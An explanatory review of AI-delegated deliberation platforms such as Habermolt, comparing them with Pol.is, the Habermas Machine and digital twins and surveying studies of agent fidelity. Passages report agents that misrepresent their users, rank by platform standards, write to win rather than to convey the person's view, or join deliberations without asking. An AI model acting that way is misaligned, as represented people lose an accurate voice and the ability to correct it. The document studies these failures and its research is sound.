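# Design choices for platforms where AI agents deliberate on people's behalf

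## How deliberation by AI agents works and what must be decided

In AI-delegated deliberation, an AI agent takes part in a group deliberation for a person who is absent and who can later correct what the agent said. The agent runs on a large language model (LLM), as chatbots like ChatGPT do. It learns the person's views, usually through an interview, and then writes, ranks or votes in their name alongside agents that represent other people. The group produces a shared statement or some other joint decision. Habermolt, which two research fellows built in 2026, was the first public platform to work this way.

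### What deliberation adds to a vote

In deliberation, people give one another reasons before they decide, in the hope that some of them will change their minds and that the decision will have more legitimacy than a vote that only counts the preferences they started with. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) links this tradition above all to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that good discussion lets the better argument prevail over coercion and bargaining power.

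Deliberation takes a lot of people's time. In a citizens' assembly, the most elaborate form of organised deliberation, randomly chosen residents hear from experts, discuss the options and vote on recommendations. *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a 2020 OECD chapter by Česnulaitytė, reports that the average assembly has 90 members, who meet for 18.8 days over 47 weeks. The citizens' jury is shorter, with an average of 34 people meeting for about four days. The OECD counted 716 deliberative processes in 28 of its member countries between 1979 and 2023. More than 80,000 people took part, an average of just over 110 per process.

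Adding seats does not help much. According to the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, a facilitated discussion works best with 6 to 12 people, so a larger assembly needs more tables and more facilitators. The political scientist James Fishkin describes the problem as a trilemma between political equality, inclusion and deliberation. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how three formats each fall short on one of these. A mass vote is equal and inclusive, but doesn't require anyone to think very hard. Online forums let everyone argue, but organised interests dominate them. Structured exercises give participants an equal voice and time to think, but leave out most of the public.

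Participating online saves people the travel, but they still have to do the reading. In *Augmented Democracy*, César Hidalgo gives the example of Decide Madrid, a website where the city's residents could decide how to spend about €30 million of public money. Only a few proposals ever drew more than a few dozen votes. Hidalgo concludes that people have enough channels for expressing themselves but lack time and "cognitive bandwidth".

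### Mediating, simulating and representing

In deliberation, AI can mediate between people who are present, simulate people who have no say over the simulation, or represent people who can correct the AI.

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is the best-known AI mediator, meaning a system that drafts group statements from what participants write. As Tessler and colleagues describe it, each member of a group of up to five writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One LLM drafts a batch of possible group statements, for example 32. Before anyone in the group sees a draft, a second model predicts how each person would rank them all, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings into a single order. The participants then rank the leading drafts themselves and write critiques of the winner. The machine uses those critiques to write revised drafts, the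 group ranks these, and everyone finally chooses between the original winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

In Tessler and colleagues' *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), a study with 5,734 participants, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and many moved towards a shared position. The AI's first drafts weighted majority and minority views roughly by their size, but the drafts written after the critiques gave the minority more weight than its share of the group.

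On Pol.is (also written Polis), participants write their own short statements, and the platform doesn't look for a single text. The paper *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. Participants vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements, one at a time, and can't reply to them. The software records the votes in a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and scores agree as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. It fills gaps with each statement's average and drops anyone who voted fewer than seven times. Principal components analysis, a standard statistical technique, then reduces the grid to a two-dimensional map that places people who vote alike close together, and a clustering algorithm sorts participants into two to five opinion groups.

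To find common ground, the software estimates for each group the chance that a member agrees with a statement, as

P = (1 + number who agreed) / (2 + number who voted),

and multiplies the results across groups. Take an invented case with one group of 80 people and another of 20. A statement that all of the 80 support and all of the 20 reject scores 0.99 × 0.05, or about 0.04. A statement that 60% of each group supports scores about 0.35, although fewer people agree with it overall. A large majority can't carry a statement alone.

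Critics dispute whether such a score amounts to consensus. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) reports that a Dutch civic association stopped using Pol.is after one trial because its leader saw no substantive connection between the statements that the software had marked as consensus. People had voted in similar patterns without discussing anything together. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites a different objection, which the scholar Volpe raised about the Habermas Machine. Volpe argues that a system tuned to win endorsement may work against deliberation, since Habermas never made consensus the goal of discussion. According to the same paper, critics of AI mediation share the view that endorsement is not a sufficient test and that people also need to be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents them.

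Both tools can process far more input than a human facilitator could, but they still need people to turn up, read and write. Simulation removes that requirement. A digital twin is a model built from data about a person to predict what that person would say or choose, and an LLM can simulate thousands of them at once. Companies such as Simile and Aaru sell this to forecast behaviour. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) object that the people being simulated cannot see, approve or correct their twins, even when the results inform decisions about their lives.

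Delegation uses much the same technology as simulation but changes who controls it. The represented person, the human on whose behalf the agent acts, supplies the views and can change what the agent did with them. That answers the objection about control, but a deeper objection remains. If deliberation matters because people change their minds while arguing, an agent that argues in their absence may lose much of the point. Low and Duys, who built the platform, concede this in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, accepting that civic habits could decay and that knowing what someone would prefer is far from having a mandate to act for them. Their modest defence is that they want agents in discussions that people never get to join because convening them costs too much. This is persuasive for a tenants' committee that would otherwise hear from nobody, but much less so for an assembly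 whose members would have come in person.

### From augmented democracy to Habermolt

The idea predates the technology needed to carry it out. Hidalgo presented it at the TED conference in 2018, according to MIT Media Lab's *Augmented Democracy*. He proposed that each citizen train a digital twin to predict how they would vote on bills before parliament. The twin would learn from questionnaires and, if the citizen agreed, from reading habits or purchases. Citizens would choose the prediction algorithm from an open marketplace and could switch at any time. Hidalgo wanted the trials to be unofficial and non-binding, partly because he thought the software of the day was hopeless.

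In his original version of augmented democracy, Hidalgo let people withdraw their information at any moment, and he listed the corrections users make when a twin predicts wrongly among the most important data the system would collect. Low and Duys are therefore unfair to him when they class augmented democracy with the simulations and write that every version of it denies people any further say over their twin. The main difference between Hidalgo's twins and agents on a deliberation platform is their task. His twins would mostly vote yes or no on bills that politicians had written, whereas an agent on a deliberation platform has to put a position into words and help write the proposal.

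*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) places AI agents that act on people's behalf between representative and direct democracy. Someone who votes for a candidate has to accept all of that candidate's policies, even if they like only half of them. An agent that handles the details could let people choose policy by policy without studying each one. In 2024, Gudiño-Rosero and two co-authors, including Hidalgo, tested the idea with LLMs trained on Brazilian voters' policy choices.

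In two systems from 2026, AI agents deliberate instead of only predicting votes. Anthis and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's "pluralistic agents", a research system for getting public input on AI policy. An agent interviews each person and then joins a group discussion in which every agent sends one message per round. A separate Policy Writer agent redrafts the policy after each round. In Habermolt, which is open to the public, agents read one another's opinions, propose texts and rank them, but do not converse. Official thinking on AI in public participation does not yet cover such systems. The OECD sorted 50 real cases from 22 countries into nine uses, such as translation, moderation and facilitation. None of the nine is an agent that stands in for an absent citizen, and the OECD wants AI to support participants without replacing them.

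### One person's view on its way through Habermolt

Low and colleagues divide any deliberative system into three stages. Representation is how a person's views enter the system, aggregation is how the system combines them into a result, and revision is how the result changes when people correct their views or change their minds. To see the choices within each stage, consider Ines, an invented user with a thirteen-year-old son. She signs up for Habermolt, which has hosted a deliberation on whether to ban social media for people under 15.

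Her agent starts with an interview. Its instructions are to chat casually, ask one question at a time and not over-interview. This makes Ines less likely to give up, but what the agent learns about her now depends heavily on a handful of questions. Low and Duys show on this same topic that a parent asked how worried they are about children's mental health online leans towards a ban, but the same parent leans against it when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers may do online. Ines has both concerns. The first decision a designer makes about her is what the agent asks and whether it has to approach an issue from more than one side.

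The agent saves whatever it considers worth keeping in its memory, a free-text document that it draws on in every later deliberation. Suppose it records that Ines fears what social media is doing to her son but omits her remark that ministers should stay out of family life. Half her view is then missing from the memory, and the agent will also leave it out of a later debate on school phones. The designer must decide what the agent may store, whether users must approve each entry, and what form the memory takes. Low and colleagues built their memory as one block of text, but they now think a platform needs separate entries that people can edit individually and trace to the contributions each entry shaped.

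Ines has set a schedule, which the platform calls a heartbeat, for her agent to look through the open deliberations and join those on which it judges that its memory can represent her. It finds the one on the social media ban and joins without asking her, a process called autonomous participation. If Ines had sent the agent there herself, it would have held a topic interview with her about that issue before writing anything. Autonomous participation lets the platform grow without being limited by its users' spare time. It also leaves the agent to judge whether it knows Ines well enough, and a more cautious designer might have it ask her for a quick confirmation first.

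Next the agent writes Ines's opinion, a short text that represents her. The instructions require two to four sentences, with a clear claim in the first and the strongest reason in the second. They forbid "however" and any presentation of both sides, and they require the agent to admit it when the memory gives no clear signal. These rules are meant to stop the LLM from producing vague, balanced text, which is sensible for someone with a firm view. But Ines is torn, and the format doesn't let the agent say so, so it presents her as a supporter of the ban. The choice of how much doubt an opinion may express therefore affects how accurately it represents the person, as well as its style.

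Aggregation begins once the opinions are in. Any agent can read them all and, if it judges that an important position is missing, add a candidate statement, which is a proposed group position that competes for adoption. One agent might propose a ban with an exception for parental consent, and another a duty on companies to check ages. The Habermas Machine has a central model draft these statements, while Habermolt leaves the drafting to the same agents that will later rank them. This spreads control over the drafting among the agents, but it also gives each agent an incentive to write what will win instead of what its person thinks.

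Every agent then ranks all the statements. Ines's agent considers how well each statement fits her values, whether it is relevant to the question, and whether it takes a clear position, and it ranks vague statements near the bottom. Only the first criterion is specific to Ines. The preference for clear positions comes from the platform, and she may well prefer a vague statement that commits the government to very little. A designer has to decide whether agents should rank statements only as the people they represent would, or also apply standards the designer considers good for the group.

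The platform computes a winner from the rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the statements in pairs. The winner is the consensus statement until another statement overtakes it. Designers could choose a different voting rule or a different form of result. For example, a platform could publish a map of disagreement, as Pol.is does, or a majority report with a minority report beside it, as many citizens' assemblies do. Designers must also decide how to handle candidate statements that arrive after the others have been ranked. The Schulze method requires complete rankings, so the platform inserts a new statement in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next run. Low and colleagues call the middle an unbiased starting position, but a person who would have ranked the new statement last is temporarily counted as preferring it to half of the others.

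Once a week, Habermolt emails each user one recent action of their agent to check. An LLM judge, a language model that scores texts in place of a human rater, compares each action with the stored memory and picks the one most likely to misrepresent the user. The opinion Ines's agent gave on the ban matches her stored memory perfectly, because the mistake is in the memory, so the check could easily miss it. What triggers a review and what the platform compares an action with may matter as much as the editing tools.

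Suppose the email does show Ines the opinion. She can rewrite it, ask the agent to rewrite it, or withdraw it. She can also change the agent's ranking, its memory and any statement it proposed. Ines adds her doubts about state control and moves the parental consent proposal to the top of her ranking. The platform immediately recomputes the winner, which her change could alter in a close contest. Because the voting rule counts rankings, changing only the opinion would not have affected the result.

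If she also corrects the memory, her agent will write differently from then on, but the opinions it has already filed in other deliberations won't change. Someone has to decide whether a correction should change those opinions too. Someone also has to decide when a result is final. Habermolt has no rounds and no automatic end, though whoever opened a deliberation may close it. A council that wanted to act on the consensus statement would need to know which day to read it.

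The table sets Habermolt beside the alternatives. It condenses a comparison by Low and colleagues and adds the assembly's closing vote from Česnulaitytė.

| System | Representation | Aggregation | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | Members speak for themselves in facilitated discussion | Joint recommendations, usually by majority vote | Members change their minds during the sessions |
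| Pol.is | People vote on short statements | Map of opinion groups | New votes and statements redraw the map |
| Habermas Machine | People write an opinion | AI drafts; predicted and real rankings pick one | Critiques lead to a new draft |
| Simulation | Model output from a profile, survey or interview | Voting rule or statistic | The operator reruns it; the people simulated have no say |
| Habermolt | Interview, memory, then an opinion by the agent | Agents write and rank statements; Schulze method picks one | People edit anything at any time; the winner updates |

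No single method can test all of these decisions. Researchers can check whether an agent answers as its person would by comparing its answers with the person's own. To measure how far an instruction to be stubborn or long-winded shifts the outcome, they need thousands of repeated deliberations, more than volunteers could sit through, so they use simulated people. Mathematicians can prove properties of voting rules without any participants. Correction is the hardest to study in a laboratory because, as Low and Duys point out, people check on their agents only when they care about the result, so the best evidence comes from the records of a live platform. The following sections cover each kind of evidence in turn, starting with evidence on accuracy.

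## Tests of agents against the people they represent

Researchers can test whether Ines's agent speaks for her by asking them both the same question and comparing the answers, but they first have to decide what the agent must get right. Its answer could use quite different words and still serve her well, or it could repeat most of what she said and leave out the one reservation she cared about.

### What "faithful" could mean

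Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, give three definitions of a digital representative. The strictest, copying, requires the agent to be exactly as likely as the person to write any given text in every situation. They consider this too demanding because it covers spelling and phrasing that have no effect on the result. It is also a poor guide to agents that nearly match the person, because a small error in one contribution changes what happens next, and the errors can build up.

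A looser definition requires the agent to have the same effect as the person at each step. The agent can choose its own words as long as they lead to a state that is worth as much, on average, to everyone taking part as the state the person would have produced. The definition becomes stricter as the agent has to pass under more decision procedures. If a designer demands the same effect under every possible procedure and every possible way of valuing what follows, the definition again requires copying the person, because the outcome of some procedure could depend on a single comma.

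The definition that Jarrett and colleagues prefer looks only at the end. An agent is faithful if the process leads to outcomes of equal expected value to the participants, whatever it wrote on the way. A perfect copy meets this standard, but so does an agent that writes formal prose for someone who writes in slang, provided the procedure responds only to content. They measure how far agents fall short of it as

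Representativity(π\*, π̃) = max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω) | π\*, τ], E[Q(ω) | π̃, τ] ).

Here π\* is how the people behave, and π̃ is how the same group behaves once agents have replaced one or more of them. The mechanism τ turns contributions into a result ω. Q gives the value of that result to each participant, E is the average over many runs, and L measures the difference between the two averages. The formula compares how well the participants do with the people and with the agents, and gives the largest gap under any mechanism in the test. Despite the name, a perfect representative scores zero.

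Suppose Ines's group will end up with either a plain ban on social media for under-15s, which she values at 0.4 out of 1, or a ban with an exception for parental consent, which she values at 0.9. When she writes for herself, a mediator produces the exception in 70% of runs, so her expected value is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. When her agent writes for her, the same mediator produces it in only 50% of runs, and her expected value falls to 0.65, a gap of 0.10. A second mediator discards unusual comments and always produces the plain ban, so Ines gets 0.4 whoever writes, and the gap is zero. The formula uses the larger gap, 0.10.

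All three definitions take the person's own behaviour as the standard. This standard suits a delegate, who mirrors the person's stated views, better than a trustee, who judges what serves the person's interests. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, wants an agent that is like a lawyer, whom people hire for expertise they lack, and not a "political clone". Such an agent might win Ines a better result than she would have won herself, but a measure of discrepancy would count the improvement as an error.

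### Replacing real critiques with an agent's

Jarrett and colleagues tested their definition on data from the Habermas Machine, which covered 1,662 episodes with 2,290 people in the UK, in groups of three to five. The agents replaced people only in critiquing the mediator's first draft. People still wrote their own opinions, so each agent always had its person's position on the question.

The team used language models with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, small by today's standards. They compared each original model with a version they had fine-tuned, or trained further, on real critiques by 1,828 of the participants. They tested the models on the other 462 people and on questions that had not come up in training. The fine-tuned models therefore learned how to write critiques from other people's examples, while the prompt supplied the opinions and critiques that the person being represented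 had given on other questions.

When critiques from the fine-tuned models replaced those of one participant or of the whole group, the predicted approval of the revised statement fell little or not at all. Critiques from the models without fine-tuning lowered it significantly in both cases. In one example, a participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. The fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model's critique included the same point. The fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model's critique agreed with the draft and praised it for capturing the nuances, so using that critique would have removed the participant's only objection.

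No participant judged the results, and the approval scores came from another language model trained to predict agreement. Jarrett and colleagues accept that human endorsement is the firmest test of a representative. They built the agents to simulate discussions and do not advocate using them in place of accountable people.

A second measurement exposes a problem with the definition. An LLM judge compared the statements produced with agents' critiques to those produced with the participants' own. When an agent replaced one participant, the choice of model made little difference, and even the worst model came within 13% of the best possible score. When agents replaced everyone, that model fell 30% short. Jarrett and colleagues attribute the small effect of replacing one participant to the mediator, which they saw disregard critiques that differed from the rest.

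This is the second mediator from Ines's example. If the mediator ignores her objection, her agent can leave it out or argue the opposite and still pass, because the outcome will be equally good or bad for her. The formula guards against this by taking the worst case over many mechanisms, but the experiment used only one, and a real platform usually runs only one. A designer who adopts this measure needs to pair it with a test of influence, such as removing or reversing a person's contribution and recording how far the result moves. If others on the platform can read the opinion, Ines also has a reason to care what it says in her name, even if it doesn't change the result.

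### Predicting Brazilians' policy choices

Many agents will have to act on issues their person has said nothing about. The 2024 Brazilian study by Gudiño-Rosero, Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo tested this situation for policy choices. Its models are now several generations old, so its comparisons are more useful than its absolute scores.

During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers on a website called Brazucracia made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals. The pairs were drawn from 67 proposals in the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, along with details about them such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation. They then tested how well the models predicted the other half's choices from those details alone.

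The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, predicted 76.7% of choices correctly, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral and Falcon scored about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models also beat a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always choose Lula's proposals and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's. They correctly predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which the rule can't be used to predict.

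The result is weaker evidence for personal agents than it looks. The models were trained and tested on the same 67 proposals, so they could learn which ones most volunteers liked regardless of their politics. The bundle rule lacks this information. A stronger baseline would always pick the more popular of the two proposals. The models also received only demographic details about the volunteers in the test, so they made the same prediction for any two with the same profile.

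For the group as a whole, the models helped much more. The researchers calculated each proposal's win rate, the share of its pairings that it won, and checked how well smaller samples reproduced the win rates among all 267 volunteers. A random 5% sample, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in win rates. Adding a model's predictions for some of the missing volunteers raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the gain shrank to 7 to 10 percentage points.

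A model that gets one choice in four wrong can still estimate public opinion well, because errors about individuals can cancel out in a total. That may be good enough for polling, but a person whose agent votes the wrong way is still misrepresented, even if another agent makes the opposite error.

Some models contradicted themselves when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals, in some cases giving the same answer less than 70% of the time. An agent that ranks a dozen statements could favour whichever comes first, so a platform should at least shuffle them. Fine-tuning reproduced the volunteers' overall preferences better than a prompt containing a summary of their favourite candidate's programme. But that prompt contained the candidate's views and not the volunteer's own, so the comparison does not show that fine-tuning beats a prompt containing a good interview with the volunteer.

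### What interviews, surveys and demographics are worth

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran the best comparison of inputs in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, and have since updated it with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. They recruited 1,052 American adults, each of whom spent about two hours telling an AI interviewer their life story and views on society and answering its follow-up questions. The participants then completed several questionnaires, including the core of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. For each person, the team gave the model different combinations of this material and asked it to predict GSS answers it had not seen. They removed survey questions that repeated something from the interview.

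When the participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, they gave the same answer only 79.5% of the time, so an agent is unlikely to match their answers much more often than that. Always picking the most common answer would be right 59.3% of the time. The useful range is the roughly 20 points between these figures. The last column of the table, calculated from Park and colleagues' results, shows how much of that range each input covers.

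| What the model has | What it asks of the person | Exact matches on the GSS | Share of the range covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: most common answer | Nothing | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographic details | A few profile questions | 60.4% | 5% |
| Self-description | One short paragraph | 59.7% | 2% |
| Interview | About two hours of talking | 69.4% | 50% |
| Other survey answers | Under an hour for most people | 69.3% | 50% |
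| Interview and survey | Nearly three hours | 72.8% | 67% |
| Interview and survey, fine-tuned model | The same, plus other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% | 79% |
| The person, two weeks later | Answering again | 79.5% | 100% |

Demographic details and a paragraph of self-description are almost useless here, so a short bio at sign-up is unlikely to be enough for a platform's agents. The questionnaires worked as well as the interview and took about half as long. Interviews were better on work, background and religion, while questionnaires were better on attitudes.

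People may not need to talk for two hours either. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. That is encouraging for Habermolt, which tells its agents not to over-interview. But a random fifth of a wide-ranging interview still touches on many subjects, whereas a casual 24-minute chat could easily stay on two or three. The full interviews revealed the answer to about one GSS question in ten, provided some basis for inferring it in about four in ten, and gave the model little evidence for the remaining half.

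Park and two of his co-authors founded the simulation company Simile after designing the study and collecting the data. The study's baselines are nevertheless stricter than is usual in this field. Researchers often report such results by dividing the agent's accuracy by the person's own consistency. By that method the combined agents score 92%, but always guessing the most common answer would score 75%.

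The same problem affects Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions that many researchers use to build digital twins. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that its twins were right 71.7% of the time, or about 87.7% of the rate at which people match their own answers when they retake the test. These figures look close to Park and colleagues', but they looked weak when *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) added the missing baselines.

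Peng and colleagues invited the original participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to misinformation, and gave the same tasks to their twins. They scored each answer by how close it came to the person's, so a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 got 0.83. The twins, built from more than two hours of questions per person, averaged 0.748. Models given only 14 demographic facts about the person averaged 0.746, a difference too small to detect. Models given no information about the person averaged 0.734, and random answers averaged 0.629.

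The twins did somewhat better at telling people apart. Their answers had a correlation of 0.20 with their humans' answers, compared with 0.15 using demographics only. A correlation of 0.20 is weak, and it was lower on political outcomes.

Rich information added 12 points in Park and colleagues' study but almost nothing in Peng and colleagues'. The difference is probably due to how closely the model's information matched what it had to predict. Park and colleagues' agents predicted a person's social attitudes from an interview about their life and views, or from their answers to neighbouring survey questions. The Twin-2K-500 questions are mostly about personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, and the new studies tested the twins on unfamiliar subjects. The choice of model is a less likely explanation, because Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1 but did no better with GPT-5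 and Gemini 3 Pro.

If so, an agent needs relevant information more than it needs a large amount. This favours interviewing the person about the topic before the agent writes anything. It also counts against autonomous participation on issues that the agent's memory barely covers, because the agent would then, like Peng and colleagues' twins, have a lot of information about the person but little that helps.

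Using data that people have already supplied elsewhere would spare them the effort of supplying more. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) used up to several hundred existing answers per person to build twins of 500 members of a long-running German household survey. On 183 questions that the models had not seen, the best twins scored 78.8% on the same kind of closeness measure that Peng and colleagues used, and their answers correlated with those of their humans at 0.59. Accuracy rose as the models received more answers, but the last quarter of the answers added little. The test was again a favourable one, because the twins were predicting answers from the same broad survey they were built from.

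What a person has said in earlier deliberations may be the most useful record. When Jarrett and colleagues tried different inputs for their critique-writing agents, the person's opinions and critiques on other questions worked best. Demographics alone did much worse, and so did a list of the person's positions without the reasons. A platform collects this kind of material as it runs, but people have to write or correct some of it themselves, because otherwise the agent will be learning from its own unchecked guesses.

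The evidence on how to store all this is mixed. Kinzinger and Hartmann got better accuracy from the raw record of answers than from a written portrait based on it, with every model they tried. But in Park and colleagues' study, reducing an interview to bullet points lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and Peng and colleagues' twins performed much the same with a summary a tenth as long as the full record. Summaries seem safe when they preserve specific answers and riskier when they turn those answers into a character sketch. Habermolt's memory is free text that an agent composes, so it could do either. Keeping the person's own words next to the summary would add little overhead.

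### When fine-tuning helps

Park and colleagues got their highest score by fine-tuning. The open model they used, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 69.0% with the interview and survey in its prompt, and 75.2% after training on other participants' material and answers. It scored only 62.2% when trained with demographics alone, so the interview and survey still contributed more than the training did.

However, the training data included other people's answers to the test questions. A platform won't have such answers when someone opens a new deliberation on, for example, parking charges. The Brazilian models had the same advantage with their 67 proposals. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Twin-2K-500 answers and tested it in their new studies, it did no better than the ordinary model given the information in its prompt.

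Jarrett and colleagues' models improved on new questions, but the task they learned was writing critiques as ordinary people do. Their starting models were also far weaker than current ones, which can write a passable critique without any training. Prompting a strong model with the person's own words is therefore the sensible default for a new platform. It also makes revision easier, since a person can read and edit a memory but cannot edit a model's weights. Fine-tuning becomes more attractive once a platform has thousands of corrected opinions, because a model could learn from them what people typically change.

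### Whose agents are less accurate

Average accuracy hides differences in how well agents predict different people, and in a deliberation those differences become unequal representation. All six Brazilian models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and graduates better than people without a degree. These gaps remained after the researchers balanced the training data. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for richer people, better-educated people and political moderates. Pew Research Center, which has run its own experiments, reports that AI estimates of American opinion capture Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate how much people disagree.

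Better inputs narrow some of these gaps. Park and colleagues found that when the model had only demographic data, its accuracy differed by 7.9 percentage points between the ideological groups it predicted best and worst. With both interview and survey data, the gap was 5.2 points. The groups differed by the same amount in how consistently they answered when they took the survey twice, so the remaining gap may reflect people who are harder to predict rather than a failing of the model. The gap by education fell from 6.9 points to 2.7.

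The interview alone helped less. It did not significantly reduce the ideological gap, and the gap between racial groups was 1.8 points larger than with demographics. The gap by religious attendance also grew slightly with the combined input. A platform that relies on conversation, as Habermolt does, should therefore not assume that longer conversations serve all users equally well. It could add a short questionnaire and compare how often users from different groups have to correct their agents, though this would miss users who never check.

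### From survey answers to open discussion

Even the best of these scores measures something narrower than how well an agent represents a person. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) argues, about Park and colleagues' earlier results, that matching someone's recorded answers is different from passing for them in conversation or keeping up with them over time. In deliberation, the difference shows up in several ways.

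Survey respondents choose from given options, whereas an agent has to work out which considerations matter and combine them. Suppose an opinion on the social media ban rests on three judgements: how harmful social media is, whether parents or the state should decide, and whether age checks would work. If an agent has a 73% chance of being right about each and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only 39% of the time. Real errors are probably not independent, but predicting most opinions is still clearly harder than predicting one survey answer.

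Surveys also count every question equally. Ines might not mind if her agent misjudges her views on nine minor issues, but mind very much if it misjudges her view on the role of the state. Two people who both tick "agree" may also differ in which compromises they would accept. One would accept a ban from the age of 13, while the other would rather have no law than a weak one. An agent given only their answers will rank the compromises the same way for both.

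Park and colleagues' results suggest that richer information about people's views does not solve this. Their participants also played five economic games for real money, in which they decided how much to share, whom to trust and whether to cooperate. The interview and survey did not help agents predict these choices. Agents given both had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for agents given demographics and 0.28 for a program that always gave the average choice. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21. The agents tended more than the participants to choose what would earn the most money. How people describe their values seems to be a poor guide to how they trade their own interests against other people's, a trade-off that comes up often in negotiating a group statement.

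The agents' attitudes also followed their political ideology too closely. The average correlation between the two was 0.26 in the real sample, 0.38 among agents given both interview and survey data, and 0.57 among agents given only demographics. People hold mixtures of views, such as a conservative who favours stricter rules for technology companies. Agents that underrepresent these mixtures make a group look more polarised than it is and remove some of the common ground that a compromise could build on.

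Few studies have directly examined how agents compromise. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) paired 800 agents in a game that 764 people had also played. Each player picked a point on a nine-step scale from safe with a small reward to dangerous with a large one, and the pair ended up halfway between the two choices. Both people and agents moved towards their partners over time, but the bolder partner moved further among people, while the more cautious one did among agents. People also responded to each other's last move, but agents showed no detectable response.

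All of the agents ran on one older model, Llama-3.3-70B, with invented attitudes to risk, and a foraging game is very different from politics. Still, the experiment shows that a group of agents can settle on a reasonable middle position even though the wrong people made the concessions, a failure that an outcome measure would miss.

Another question is whether agents change their minds as people would. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, put agents with Korean citizens' profiles into groups of six, three on each side of an issue. Over three rounds, between 35% and 50% of them switched sides. Persuasion doesn't seem to explain most of this, because when the researchers ran the same agents again without letting them see what the others wrote, the groups ended up in nearly the same place in five of the six models tested. *On the possibilities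 and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) cites earlier studies with similar findings, in which agents playing a role drift towards the model's default position and groups of them converge more than human groups do.

Jang and colleagues also compared agents with a real deliberation. In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens spent three days discussing whether to finish two nuclear reactors. Among those who took a side, support for resuming construction was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they had studied the information, and 59.2% at the end. The researchers built 498 agents from the records of real survey respondents, matched to the panel. Depending on the model, between 29% and 89% of the agents favoured construction at the start, and with every model a majority opposed it at the end. The researchers gave each agent only five facts about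 the person it represented, including age, occupation and party, so we can infer little from this test about agents built from thorough interviews.

Two of the findings could also apply to better-informed agents. An agent changed sides far less often when the researchers restated its starting position in a single line. A platform like Habermolt gives its agents the memory each time they act, so they will probably keep their positions too. This protects people from having their agents talked out of their views while they are away, but good arguments from others also have little effect until the person comes back and reads them.

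Agents were also less likely to accept an argument when the researchers attributed it to another participant than when it had no source. When the researchers presented the argument as something the agent itself had said earlier, between 81% and 93% of agents switched to it. A mistake recorded in the memory as Ines's own view could well have a similar effect on her agent, and the other agents would be unlikely to persuade it otherwise.

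A better test of an agent's fidelity would have people rank the same candidate statements as their agent, before seeing anything it had written. They would also mark any statements they could not accept and say how much the issue matters to them. They would repeat the task two weeks later to show how stable their own rankings are. Researchers could then check whether the agent put the unacceptable statements at the bottom, which will matter more to many people than whether it ordered the top statements correctly.

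## Simulations of how instructions change an agent's votes and influence

Even an agent that knew a person's views perfectly would need instructions about how to use them. It could repeat those views or weigh them against the person's interests, and it could argue hard for them or look for a compromise. Most studies of how much these instructions matter use invented people. A language model writes a description of each person and then plays that person.

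Simulated people are a poor guide to what a real public would decide. Jang and colleagues put eight policy questions from national surveys to 640 simulated Koreans, each with a demographic profile and a written life story. Within demographic groups, the share choosing a given answer was off by 29 percentage points on average. The simulation predicted differences between groups no better than chance. When real Koreans in one group favoured a position more than those in another, the simulated groups differed in the same direction in 49 of 110 comparisons and in the opposite direction in 51. The simulated people were also too alike. Two of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same pair of answers to a survey question 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real respondents.

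Simulations are more useful for comparing instructions. If researchers decide at random whether an agent writes 10 words or 100, a consistent difference in the results must come from the length, however unrealistic the simulated people are. This can show a designer whether an instruction changes the results and in which direction. The effect may be larger or smaller for real people, whose views vary more. A model also generates the simulated people's reports of feeling well represented, so those reports may not reflect how real people would feel.

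### Repeating a person's views or judging their interests

In 1774 the politician Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that a representative owes them his judgement, and that he "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". Burke was arguing that representatives should act as trustees, who use their own judgement, rather than as delegates, who vote as the voters would.

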